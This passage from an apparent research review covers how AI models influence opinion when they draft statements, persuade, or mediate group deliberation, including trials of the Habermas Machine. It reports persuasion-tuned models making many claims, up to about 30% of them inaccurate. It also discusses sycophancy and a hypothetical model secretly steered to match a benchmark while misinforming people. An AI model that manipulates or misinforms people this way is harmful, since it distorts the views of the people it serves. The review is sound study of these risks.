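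The correction also made the drafts less popular. Writers preferred the model's version to their own in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9% without it. The selected drafts seemed less extreme but also less confident and less clear, because readers' impressions of these qualities are correlated (0.60 for extremity and confidence). Röttger's team conclude that developers have little incentive to offer less distorting assistants. The organiser of a deliberation is in a different position, because the process can work even if nobody prefers the model's draft.

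Reranking is better suited to correcting a tendency across many participants than to checking one person's paragraph, because the reward model's average error was larger than the overstatement it was meant to correct. Its estimates of how extreme the writer's own text would have seemed were off by 9.3 points on average.

### What the drafts do to other participants

Participants in a deliberation usually read one another's opinions, so a change in how someone comes across can affect everyone else. In one follow-up experiment, 802 readers played a game that measures trust. They had 20p for each paragraph and could pass any part of it to the author. The researchers told them that the author would receive three times that amount and could return some. Readers passed on 1.56p more when a model had drafted the paragraph. In another experiment, 7,996 people rated their own positions before and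 after reading. On a 100-point scale, the model-drafted paragraphs moved them 1.41 points further toward the position argued than the human-written ones did.

The advantages in trust and persuasion were largest, at 2.49p and 2.87 points, where the draft had most changed readers' impression of the writer. Where it had changed the impression little, the trust advantage was 0.58p and the persuasion advantage was undetectable. Röttger's team take this as a sign that the distortion itself causes the effects. But the models changed weak paragraphs the most, so the heavily changed drafts were probably compared with poorer human writing, which may explain some of their advantage. Either way, if only some members of a group use a model, their opinions are likely to have more influence than the others'.

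### Is the draft a better account of the opinion?

Some people write badly about things they understand well, so their own paragraph is a poor record of their opinion. A model that makes them sound surer and better informed might be correcting that error. Of the writers who preferred the model's version, 52% said it reflected their opinion better than their own text had. These writers made up about a third of all cases. The large gains for hesitant writers also fit this explanation, as does the finding that drafts made people much more likely to pass for native English speakers. Passing for a native speaker could help participants whom others would otherwise take less seriously.

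Readers formed less accurate impressions of writers when a model had drafted the text. Röttger's team asked writers and readers the same questions about the writer, such as how confident the writer was, and compared their answers. If the drafts had recovered opinions that people had failed to express, the readers' impressions should have been more accurate. The result is an average, so the draft may still have represented some people better, and people's reports of their own confidence can be wrong. But it is strong evidence against the idea that drafts usually represent people better than their own words.

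Most writers preferred the model's draft to their own paragraph even when the model had received only their rating and had to supply every reason itself. A writer may well agree with those reasons, but the group would assume these were the reasons the writer had come to that position, and could build its statement on arguments that no participant had made.

Approving a draft only requires finding nothing objectionable in it. Bhat and colleagues saw people apply this easier test in co-writing. People's opinions can also shift after co-writing. If something similar happens with whole drafts, participants may come to hold the opinion they approved, so the text would match their current view but not their prior one. Satisfaction is no better than approval as a guide to whether a draft expresses the participant's own view. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, people who relied heavily on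 the model felt that their essay was much less in their own voice, yet they were as satisfied with it as people who had written alone.

Approving a text, like endorsing a group statement, therefore shows only that a participant is willing to put their name to it. Determining whether the text states the view they arrived with requires a record of that view from before the model was involved.

### Defending answers they never gave

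People sometimes accept a much cruder substitution. In choice-blindness experiments, researchers secretly replace a person's choice with one they didn't make and ask them to explain it, and many people give reasons for it. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a trick questionnaire that reversed some of people's answers about moral issues. 69% of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had marked. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered people's answers during a Swedish election campaign, on issues that divided the two main coalitions. Participants detected no more than 22% of the changes.

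*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) tested whether false answers have a lasting effect on people's attitudes. At Lund University, 140 people, and 232 more in a replication, rated 12 policy statements on a tablet. The software moved two of each person's answers to the opposite side of the scale, and an experimenter then went through four answers with them, including those two. Half the participants only read their answers out, and the other half also explained them. Participants could change any answer by pressing a button.

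Participants corrected about half of the altered answers, most often when they had been confident in their original answers. A week after letting an altered answer stand, people who had only read it aloud were still about 10 points out of 100 closer to it than they had been at first, and people who had explained it were about 20 points closer.

Those figures overstate the effect of the trick because they cover only the altered answers people accepted, which were on opinions they had held less firmly from the start. Across all altered answers, including the ones people corrected, the shift was about 12 points within minutes, compared with answers the software had left alone. After a week, it was roughly 5 points in one experiment and 7 in the other. The extra effect of explaining is also less certain than it looks, because it appears only among accepted answers, and people who had to explain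 themselves accepted somewhat fewer.

Strandberg and colleagues reject the conclusion that their participants were irrational. A record of what you answered is normally good evidence of what you think, so it is reasonable to give it some weight. The same reasoning applies to a paragraph with a participant's name on it, although people who approve a model's draft are not deceived, because they know they didn't write it. The parallel is probably closest later in a deliberation, when a participant has half forgotten how the text was written and has to defend it to the others, but none of these experiments tested that situation.

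Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran a version of this experiment with AI-written text. Fifty people chose the better of two chatbot answers and then justified their choice, but on some trials the page showed them the answer they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen. They did not object to 91% of these swaps. But they had no personal stake in the answers, so the result is a poor guide to how carefully people would read their own political opinions.

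Some people who appear to show choice blindness notice the swap but don't mention it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) swapped photographs that 41 participants had picked as the more beautiful of a pair. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. When the researchers revealed the trick, participants correctly identified 83% of the swaps they had let pass. Their pupils had also widened at swapped pictures, even when they said nothing. Some had thought they pressed the wrong key, and others had assumed the swaps were part of the experiment. In a second experiment, which used faces, 23 people could identify only 29% of the swaps they hadn't mentioned.

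Some participants may have noticed that the model had replaced their opinion in the draft and said nothing. That doesn't easily explain the results from Lund, because people who privately kept their own view would have had little reason to answer differently a week later. But it makes approval of a draft even weaker evidence of what a participant thinks, because someone who notices a substitution and doesn't object leaves the same record as someone who never noticed. Wu makes this point about the labelling of training data.

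The effects on political choices vary. According to *Depolarizing American voters*, false feedback made people in the United States see themselves as more open to rival candidates, at least briefly. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found no change in voting intentions in Argentina. But participants were less confident in the altered answers, even when they had not noticed the change. Asking people how confident they are in a draft might therefore reveal a mismatch with their views that they would not correct on their own.

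### When rewording helps

The best evidence for letting a model rephrase what people write comes from Argyle and colleagues' study of conversations about gun laws. The benefit went mainly to the person receiving the reworded messages, and it grew with use. After four rewording offers, the partners of assisted writers scored about six percentage points higher on willingness to respect their political opponents than people in unassisted chats. The assisted writers also became more respectful of opponents, though they didn't find the conversation any better. Views on gun policy changed no more than they did in unassisted chats.

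The rewordings that participants accepted contained more hedging and more acknowledgement of the other side than the original messages. This change in tone was nearly the opposite of the one produced by the drafts in Röttger's study. So models don't inevitably make people sound surer of themselves, at least when their task is to make a message more considerate.

Rewording can improve a conversation and still leave the partner with the wrong idea of what the sender thinks. The rewordings kept to the same topics, but a rewording can soften the sender's position on background checks without changing the subject. Some of the respect that partners perceived also came from the software, although the sender had agreed to express it. To test whether the messages still represented their senders, researchers would have to ask partners to estimate the sender's position and compare those estimates with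 the sender's own rating.

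## Discussing the issue with a model

Participants often want to talk a question over before they write anything. The neighbour who gave the street closure a 3 might ask a chatbot how closures affected traffic elsewhere, object that he leaves for work at eight, and give it a 5 after the conversation. The model's arguments may have changed his rating, but he could also have changed it after thinking about the school run for ten minutes on his own. People also rarely give exactly the same answer twice.

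A control group separates these explanations. Everyone rates their agreement with a statement, a randomly chosen group discusses it with a model, and everyone rates their agreement again. If average agreement rises from 40 to 52 among those who discussed the statement and from 40 to 43 in the control group, the conversation accounts for 9 of the 12 points. The first rating makes the estimate more precise and shows whose ratings changed.

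The control group needs another activity while the treatment group discusses the issue with a model. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), some people in the control group watched a video unrelated to politics. Other researchers have the control group chat with a model about a harmless topic, so that any effect of simply using a chatbot cancels out. Some experiments have no neutral group and instead compare people whose model argued for opposite sides. That difference is close to what drafter influence means in a deliberation, but if both models are equally persuasive, it is about twice the effect of either one alone.

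### Models told to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far, in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the model which side to take and gave it one of eight strategies. Participants could stop after two exchanges without losing their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. On average, the conversations moved people 9.4 points toward that side on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The shift was 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

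In the British study, a conversation with GPT-4o shifted people's views 41% more than a 200-word message written by the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52%. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages in the United States, but the British difference was only about three points, which a smaller study could easily miss.

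Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective of the eight strategies. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values did worse than that basic instruction, as did deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's own experiences. Tailoring arguments with information about each person added less than half a point on average.

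How a model was trained affected its persuasiveness more than tailoring did. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most, then sent that reply. This added 2.3 points for open models but only about 0.6 for commercial ones. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. But two versions of GPT-4o, released less than eight months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. An organiser who accepts a routine model update could therefore unknowingly change the model's influence on participants.

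*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) compared models that advocated for opposing candidates during three national elections. In the United States, 2,306 people talked with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Afterwards, the two groups differed by 2.9 points on a 100-point scale of preference between the candidates. The equivalent gap was 10.0 points in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. When the researchers told the model not to use facts and evidence, the gap shrank to about 4 points in Canada and 2 in Poland.

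The effect in the United States came mostly from voters who opposed the model's candidate. According to Science in Poland, the model for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her, and the model for Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points toward him. These shifts are small, but Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

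A local consultation probably has more in common with another of Lin and colleagues' experiments, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Few people can have had a settled opinion on psychedelics, or have one on closing a particular street, whereas most Americans had long since made up their minds about Trump. Among 193 people without an extreme view, those whose model argued for a yes vote ended up 22.7 points more favourable to the measure than those whose model argued for a no vote. The sample is small, but even the low end of the margin of error is 17 points.

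Lin and colleagues' participants knew that the model would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out. Someone who takes the chatbot for a neutral helper has less reason to be on guard. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested disclosure on 60 British policy issues where persuasion had been strong. Telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and showing them its instructions, made it less persuasive. Warnings had no effect in the co-writing and drafting experiments. Perhaps people can more easily discount an argument when they know which side the speaker has to argue than when they know only that the text may be biased.

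### Many claims, not all of them true

Hackenburg and colleagues found that strategies that produced more checkable factual claims per conversation were also more persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points and produce 22 claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate.

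The false claims look like a by-product of how many claims the model makes, not the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told a Llama model to make things up, it produced more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce 25 facts in nine minutes may run out of accurate ones.

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), gives more direct evidence that quantity matters. It compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders on ten British policy issues. The humans included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted people's opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a non-political topic did,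 and the models shifted opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The models typically replied with 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, the number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had trained against them. People also enjoyed those conversations less, but the largest drops were in how much they felt they had learned and how strong they found the arguments.

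People could hardly tell when a persuader was making false claims. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had made things up. In a deliberation, they would then repeat those claims to the group as things they had learned.

### Months after the conversation

One month after the 2025 experiments, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Lin and colleagues report a similar figure for the American election, about a third, but on weaker evidence. They compared how far each person had moved right after the conversation with how far that person still was from their original position more than a month later. When they compared the two randomly assigned groups directly, the remaining gap in candidate preference was about a quarter of the original and too small to distinguish from zero. They reasonably argue that the direct comparison had too few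 people to detect so small an effect, but it remains uncertain whether any effect lasted.

The longest follow-up comes from the study of expert persuaders. In September 2026, the researchers asked 2,782 of its participants for their opinions again, five to ten months after their conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4. Only the models' remaining effect was distinguishable from zero. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, but they used the same measures and statistical models as before.

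Some smaller studies report no fading. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a shift in moral judgements was still present two weeks later, though the result comes from about 50 people and was barely statistically significant. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) found the same persistence over 14 days in a 400-person experiment that compared people whose chatbot helped them reflect with a control group. These results don't conflict with a decline over many months, because they cover only two weeks.

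On the best current evidence, a conversation with a persuasive model has a large effect on people's opinions that day and a small one by the following year. If a group makes its decision the same day, its members may hold views closer to their original ones for most of the time the decision is in force. A shift in opinion also doesn't reliably predict what people will do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites earlier experiments, reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), in which models' effects on attitudes did not track their effects on actions such as signing a petition. An organiser therefore can't infer how people will vote on a group statement from how far their positions have moved.

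### Asking a slanted model for help

In a deliberation, a model that gives one-sided answers is a more realistic risk than one told to win people over. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats a version of GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions that made it liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants knew only that they would use an AI to complete some tasks.

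In one task, participants gave opinions on obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. Most used the model like a search engine, and about four in five began by asking what the subject was. In the other task, they played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans. They proposed a split, got the model's comments and then decided. Nearly half asked for the model's opinion.

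Participants moved their budgets from their own first proposals toward the model's side. Democrats who consulted the conservative model cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal model cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. All four changes differed significantly from those participants made with the neutral model. Participants who recognised the bias moved as much as those who did not.

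A chatbot's slant can affect people's decisions without being partisan. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) controlled the content of the chatbot's answers and varied the values that framed them. Among 336 people deciding on American defence spending, those with a value-framed chatbot changed their budgets significantly compared with those who had a neutral one.

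In the opinion task, the liberal model appeared to have no effect on topics that liberals usually support. Fisher and colleagues found that this was because the neutral model had also moved members of both parties in the liberal direction. The neutral model had declined to take a side on 76% of the items in a political questionnaire, but it still shifted opinion when people asked it for information. If the researchers had assumed it had no effect, they would have concluded that liberal slant doesn't shift opinion. A neutral model is a useful comparison, but measuring its own effect requires a group that doesn't discuss the topic at all.

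### Models asked only to discuss

Opinions sometimes seem to shift even when nobody is trying to change them. Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which chatbots' ordinary summaries of historical events influenced readers' social and political opinions. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 31% of people changed their opinion after talking with a balanced chatbot, compared with 59% after talking with one that always disagreed with them. But only 83 people took part. All three groups also discussed the topic with a chatbot, so some of the 31% might have changed their minds without one.

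*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) is the best test of ordinary discussion. Each of its 4,088 American participants was assigned one of 12 topics and rated the policy proposals on that topic from 0 to 10. There were 65 proposals in all, such as ranked-choice voting and cash grants of $1,000 a month for every adult. Three-quarters of participants then discussed their topic with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. The other quarter chatted with one of the same models about travel. Everyone then rated the proposals again.

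The researchers did not tell the model to take a side, and they encouraged participants to treat it as a discussion partner. The discussions averaged ten minutes, and 44% of the people who had them said afterwards that their views had changed. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on questions about American politics and 1.30 points on questions about how chatbots should behave.

The average change of 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 10 in DeliberationBench doesn't show that ordinary discussion is as powerful as deliberate persuasion, even though it is proportionally the same as the 9.4 points that persuasive models achieved on a 100-point scale in 2025. The persuasion figure is net movement toward one side, after subtracting the control group. The DeliberationBench figure is an average of absolute changes, which counts a move in either direction as positive. Suppose the five neighbours,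 who began at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, talk to a chatbot and finish at 2, 2, 6, 6 and 9. Their average absolute change is 0.8, but their average position is still 5.

Absolute changes also include random variation. If nobody's view changed, but each rating varied randomly around the person's real view with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the average absolute difference between two ratings would be about 0.9. People who discussed their topic changed significantly more than people who chatted about travel, so the discussions did have an effect, but the averages of 0.94 and 1.30 don't show how large it was. Hewitt and colleagues describe the shifts as modest compared with those produced by models instructed to persuade.

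### Comparing the shifts with deliberative polls

Hewitt and colleagues wanted to know both how strong the influence was and whether it was acceptable. They took all 65 proposals from four of Fishkin's deliberative polls, held between 2019 and 2023, in which Americans had read balanced briefings, argued in small groups and questioned experts. For each proposal, they compared the average opinion shift after talking with a model to the average shift in the poll.

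Proposals that gained more support in the polls also tended to gain more after conversations with models. The association was statistically significant for the political questions (p = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (p = 0.01). It was absent among people who had chatted about travel, so merely using a chatbot or answering the same questions twice does not explain it. It also held within groups defined by party or initial opinion.

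Opinion shifts after talking with a model can correlate positively with shifts in a poll even when some go in opposite directions. Suppose three proposals moved by +0.2, −0.1 and −0.4 in a poll, and by +0.7, +0.4 and +0.1 after people talked with a model. The correlation is perfect, although the model moved people the opposite way from the poll on two of the three. Adding the same amount to every shift leaves a correlation unchanged, so the test can't detect a model that makes people a little more favourable to any proposal they discuss. This lean is worth checking for because no model in the Swedish writing tests mostly opposed any proposal by default.

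Conversations with models also did not bring participants closer together, which was one of the main benefits of the polls. On the political questions, the spread of opinions (the standard deviation) fell by 0.13 in the polls and rose by 0.11 after conversations with models. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls and did not change detectably with the models. The increase in spread was not significantly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07), so it is weak evidence that models polarise people, though better evidence that they don't depolarise them as a deliberative poll does.

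Hewitt and colleagues suspect sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell people what they want to hear, but they did not test this. Sycophancy would be consistent with experiments in which models adapted their stance to a user's apparent politics. However, *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment with 1,968 people whose result, stated in the title, is hard to reconcile with the idea that chatbots harden people's existing beliefs. Another, simpler explanation is that members of a deliberative poll read the same briefing and have to answer people who disagree with them, while someone alone with a chatbot decides what to ask and never meets an opponent.

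The six models had similar effects on people's opinions. Hewitt and colleagues found a significant difference between them on only one of the 12 topics, emissions targets, and it was no longer significant after they corrected for running 12 tests. People rated GPT-5 well below DeepSeek for quality, but this had little bearing on how their opinions moved.

The experiment could have missed sizeable differences between models, though, because only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a comparison of that size would reliably detect a difference between two models on a proposal only if it were about 0.9 points or more. Models that share a lean, as those in IssueBench did, would also have similar effects, which only the comparison with the travel group could reveal.

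### Does matching a poll make influence legitimate?

The case for using deliberative polls as a standard is that people who disagree about a policy might still agree on a fair way to discuss it. Hewitt and colleagues worry about influence that favours a political side, has no connection to the truth, or bypasses a person's own judgement. They think deliberative polls largely avoid all three, because participants hear balanced information and opposing views and change their minds for reasons they accept. If a model moves people in the same direction as these polls do, that is some initial reason to think its influence is acceptable too.

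The weak point is the inference from people's final opinions to how they reached them. A deliberative poll has authority because of the process behind its results, and a model can lead people to the same opinions by other means. A model secretly instructed to shift opinion on every proposal the way the polls did, using whatever claims work, would do extremely well on the benchmark. Since people can barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, it could do so while misinforming them. Hewitt and colleagues anticipate part of this problem, warning developers not to train models to match the polls and acknowledging that similar shifts may come from very different mechanisms.

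The researchers also have reservations about the standard itself. Someone has to choose what goes into the briefing materials, and no choice is free of bias. The ideal behind the polls comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data are American. Polls also go out of date, so the researchers left out immigration and other issues where the facts had changed. And a model could occasionally be right where a poll was wrong, for example by supplying information that the participants never heard, and the benchmark would then count the improvement as a fault.

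If Revel and Pénigaud are right about collective will, a deliberative poll is only one respectable procedure among several. A citizens' assembly with different experts might have shifted opinion in a different direction, so a model that passes when compared with the poll could fail when compared with the assembly.

The benchmark is more convincing as a way to detect possible problems than as proof that a model is fair. When a model shifts opinion in the opposite direction from a careful deliberation, somebody should find out why. Hewitt and colleagues recommend examining such cases one by one, and would be most concerned if the divergence benefited the company that made the model. When both shift opinion in the same direction, the organiser can rule out some kinds of slant but still doesn't know whether the model's claims were true or whether it raised the strongest objections. Organisers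 could learn that by reading a sample of the conversations, which they would have to do anyway for a question like the school street, where there is no deliberative poll for comparison.

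## The Habermas Machine trials

When a model drafts a statement for a group, any bias in the text reaches every member at once. The best-known trials of such a model tested the Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Groups were less divided afterwards, and opinion in a citizens' assembly moved in a common direction on several issues. The researchers found no evidence that the machine's own bias had caused this movement, but their test could have detected only some kinds of bias.

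### From five opinions to one statement

The researchers ran the experiments in 2023 and built the machine from two versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind language model far weaker than today's models. The larger version, with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), writes statements. The smaller one, with 1.4 billion, predicts how much each participant will agree with each statement.

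A session lasted about an hour and covered three questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. For each question, each member of a group, usually of five people, had five minutes to write an opinion privately. These opinions averaged 65 words. Participants did not talk to one another. Professional mediators sometimes work the same way, meeting each side separately before making a proposal to everyone. Participants knew that an algorithm wrote the statements.

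The larger model wrote 16 candidate statements from the five opinions. The smaller model then used each participant's opinion to score the candidates for that participant. It had learned to do this from rankings made by earlier participants, using a standard formula for preferences. If statement A scores a and statement B scores b, the predicted probability that the participant prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). This is 50% when the scores are equal and 73% when A scores one point higher.

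The machine turned the scores into a predicted ranking for each participant and counted these rankings as votes in a simulated election. It used the Schulze method, which compares the candidate statements two at a time. A statement that beats every other one wins. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method picks a winner based on how strong the victories were. Near-identical statements do not split the vote under this method, which matters when one model writes all the candidates.

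The machine repeated the procedure to produce several statements. The real participants ranked them, and the same rule decided the winner. Each participant then wrote a private critique of the winning statement. The machine used the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner to write revised statements, which the group also ranked. Finally, each participant chose between the first winner and the winning revised statement.

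In the street example, the neighbour who drives to work at eight would write a paragraph about his commute. The smaller model might predict from it that he prefers a one-term trial to a permanent closure. If the winning statement left out people with early shifts, he could complain, and the revision might add an exemption for residents.

Participants preferred the revised statement 64–68% of the time, perhaps partly because they had put work into it. To check, Tessler and colleagues had 50 more groups compare revised statements based on their critiques with others written without them. The groups ranked the statements based on their critiques higher, so the feedback improved the text.

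The simulated election filters out statements that most members would dislike, but it can choose only from what the larger model wrote. If all 16 candidate statements favour closing the street, the winning one will too. In a 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues report that the election raised endorsement more than any other part of the system. They also acknowledge that the system did nothing to ensure diverse candidates beyond barring exact duplicates.

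Both models were trained on participants' reactions, so the system was optimized for endorsement. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* examines this choice of values. The system could not check facts, and nothing in its training directly rewarded neutrality. Most of these participants came from an online recruitment platform that had few people over 65. If they shared a political leaning, the system could have learned to write what they liked.

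### How far opinions moved

Participants rated how much they agreed with a one-sentence answer to each question, such as "Taxes are too high", before the first discussion and after the last. The difference between the two ratings measures opinion shift. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), which describes the machine's predecessor, had used the same kind of sentence to measure how divided a group was at the start.

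The main result is a rise in what the researchers call group agreement, the percentage of a group that agrees with the sentence minus the percentage that disagrees. A group with four members in favour and one against scores 80 − 20 = 60 points. In the three main sets of sessions, with 1,692 people in total, average group agreement rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points. The share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6% in the first set, with similar increases in the other two.

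An average rise of eight points is modest. When one member of a group of five moves from the minority to the majority, the score rises by 40 points, so a rise of eight is equivalent to one such move in every five discussions. The score also counts only which side people are on, so a rise in group agreement usually accompanies convergence but does not guarantee it. Suppose the neighbours rate the closure 3, 3, 5, 5 and 5 on the seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral, and end at 1, 6, 6, 6 and 6. Group agreement has risen from 20 to 60, but the gap between the lowest and highest ratings has grown from two to five.

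Participants' accounts also suggest limited change. They said their view had moved closer to the group's after 30.1% of rounds, had not changed after 60.3%, and had moved in some other way after 4.6%. But when asked what best expressed their current view, they picked the final group statement over their original opinion 66.6% of the time. So in at least a quarter of rounds, people preferred the group's text while saying their view had not changed. Röttger's team found a similar preference for a model's wording when the model drafted opinions for individuals.

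Opinions moved toward the majority more often than away from it. The initial majority grew in 29–32% of rounds and the minority in 20–26%. People who endorsed the final statement more strongly also ended up closer to where the other members had started. Tessler and colleagues take this as a sign that a good statement helps people shift. It could equally mean that people already moving toward the group's view rated its statement higher.

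### Reading, talking and human mediators

Participants learn from a group statement what others in their group think, and this alone might change their minds. To test this, the researchers had 372 people in 75 groups rate one another's opinions instead of statements from the machine. Group agreement did not change significantly (−0.5 points, p = 0.64), and the difference from the main sessions was statistically significant.

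This is good evidence that the machine's sessions had an effect that reading five opinions does not. It is less clear which part of the sessions caused it. Participants in the comparison groups didn't write critiques or see a second round of texts, so they spent less time on each question and wrote less about it. Writing can change opinions, as Vaidis and colleagues showed in their tuition-fee experiment.

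The comparison also doesn't show that people need a mediator to converge, since reading opinions is a poor substitute for discussing them. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 1,173 Americans discussed a policy by text chat in groups of three. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes answering a chatbot's questions about their own reasoning, some wrote down their thoughts alone, and some watched an unrelated video. No model took part in the discussions or drafted anything for the groups. Even in the groups that had watched the video, the distance between the most extreme opinions fell by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.45 in the groups that had written alone and 0.56 in those that had used the chatbot. The Habermas Machine trials had no groups that simply talked, so they can't show whether its statements reduce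 division more than conversation does.

The trials included human drafters. The researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to be the mediator, who was trained and promised a bonus for statements the group preferred. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and chose the machine's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were about 20 words longer on average, but people endorsed them more strongly even after the researchers adjusted for length. Another 155 people, who had not taken part, rated the machine's statements as clearer and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. Their ratings did not differ significantly on how fairly the statements summarised the group or whether they included the minority's view.

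These mediators were amateurs. As *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, points out, they came from the same pool as the other participants, so the result is little evidence of how the machine compares with a professional mediator.

In the rounds where the human's statement won, groups converged about as much as they did with the machine. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the convergence may come from the procedure (private opinions, then a proposed compromise) rather than from anything particular to AI. That seems plausible, though they had not planned this analysis in advance, and the rounds that humans won may have been the ones where agreement was easiest. Participants had also read the machine's statement in all of those rounds, so the results don't show what a human drafter would achieve alone.

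Equal convergence also does not show where the groups ended up, as with the neighbours and models A and B. To find out, the researchers would have had to give some groups only human-written statements and others only machine-written ones, then compare the groups' average positions on the same questions.

### Nine questions for a citizens' assembly

In most of the trials, different groups discussed different questions, which makes a common direction of opinion shift hard to see. The citizens' assembly avoided this problem because every group discussed the same nine questions. In April and May 2023, 200 people met online for three weekly one-hour sessions. The Sortition Foundation, which recruits people for such assemblies by lottery, had chosen them to match the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They heard no experts and received no briefing.

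Group agreement rose as it had in the earlier trials. On five of the nine questions, opinion across the groups also moved in one direction:

| Proposal | Agreed before | Agreed after | Evidence for a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% | p < 0.001 |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% | p < 0.001 |
| Encourage more national pride | 42% | 57% | p < 0.05 |
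| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | p < 0.05 |
| Reach net zero emissions by 2050 | 75% | 80% | p < 0.05 |

The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory. Because it tested nine questions, one of the weaker results could easily be due to chance, but the shifts on prisons and asylum are too clear to be explained that way. Opinion on rejoining the European Union did not move. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, though the change in ratings was not statistically significant (p = 0.156). The other two questions concerned the retirement age and whether the internet has been good for humanity.

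A common shift can occur without a biased drafter. People may have thought about prisons for the first time and found the case for fewer prisoners stronger. The general movement toward the majority view could also produce a common shift. Most people already supported a higher minimum wage, net zero and a smaller prison population, so in most groups this movement would have raised support further. This explanation fits asylum and national pride less well, because fewer than half of participants supported either proposal at the start.

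All five shifts were toward agreeing with the proposal as worded. A drafter that generally favors whatever a question proposes would produce the same pattern, and the Swedish writing tests hinted at such a tendency. People also tend to agree with survey statements, but that would affect their answers both before and after the discussion.

The simplest way to choose between these explanations would be to ask similar people the same questions twice, with a discussion in between but no machine. The published article describes no such group in the assembly, but its public data contain rows labelled "MOCK control condition". Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) reused the data in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* and found that 710 of the 3,060 entries for ratings of winning statements had no value because they belonged to this condition. They left those rows out and do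 not explain what the condition involved. If the people in it rated their positions before and after without reading real statements from the machine, their answers could provide the missing comparison.

### The researchers' test for bias

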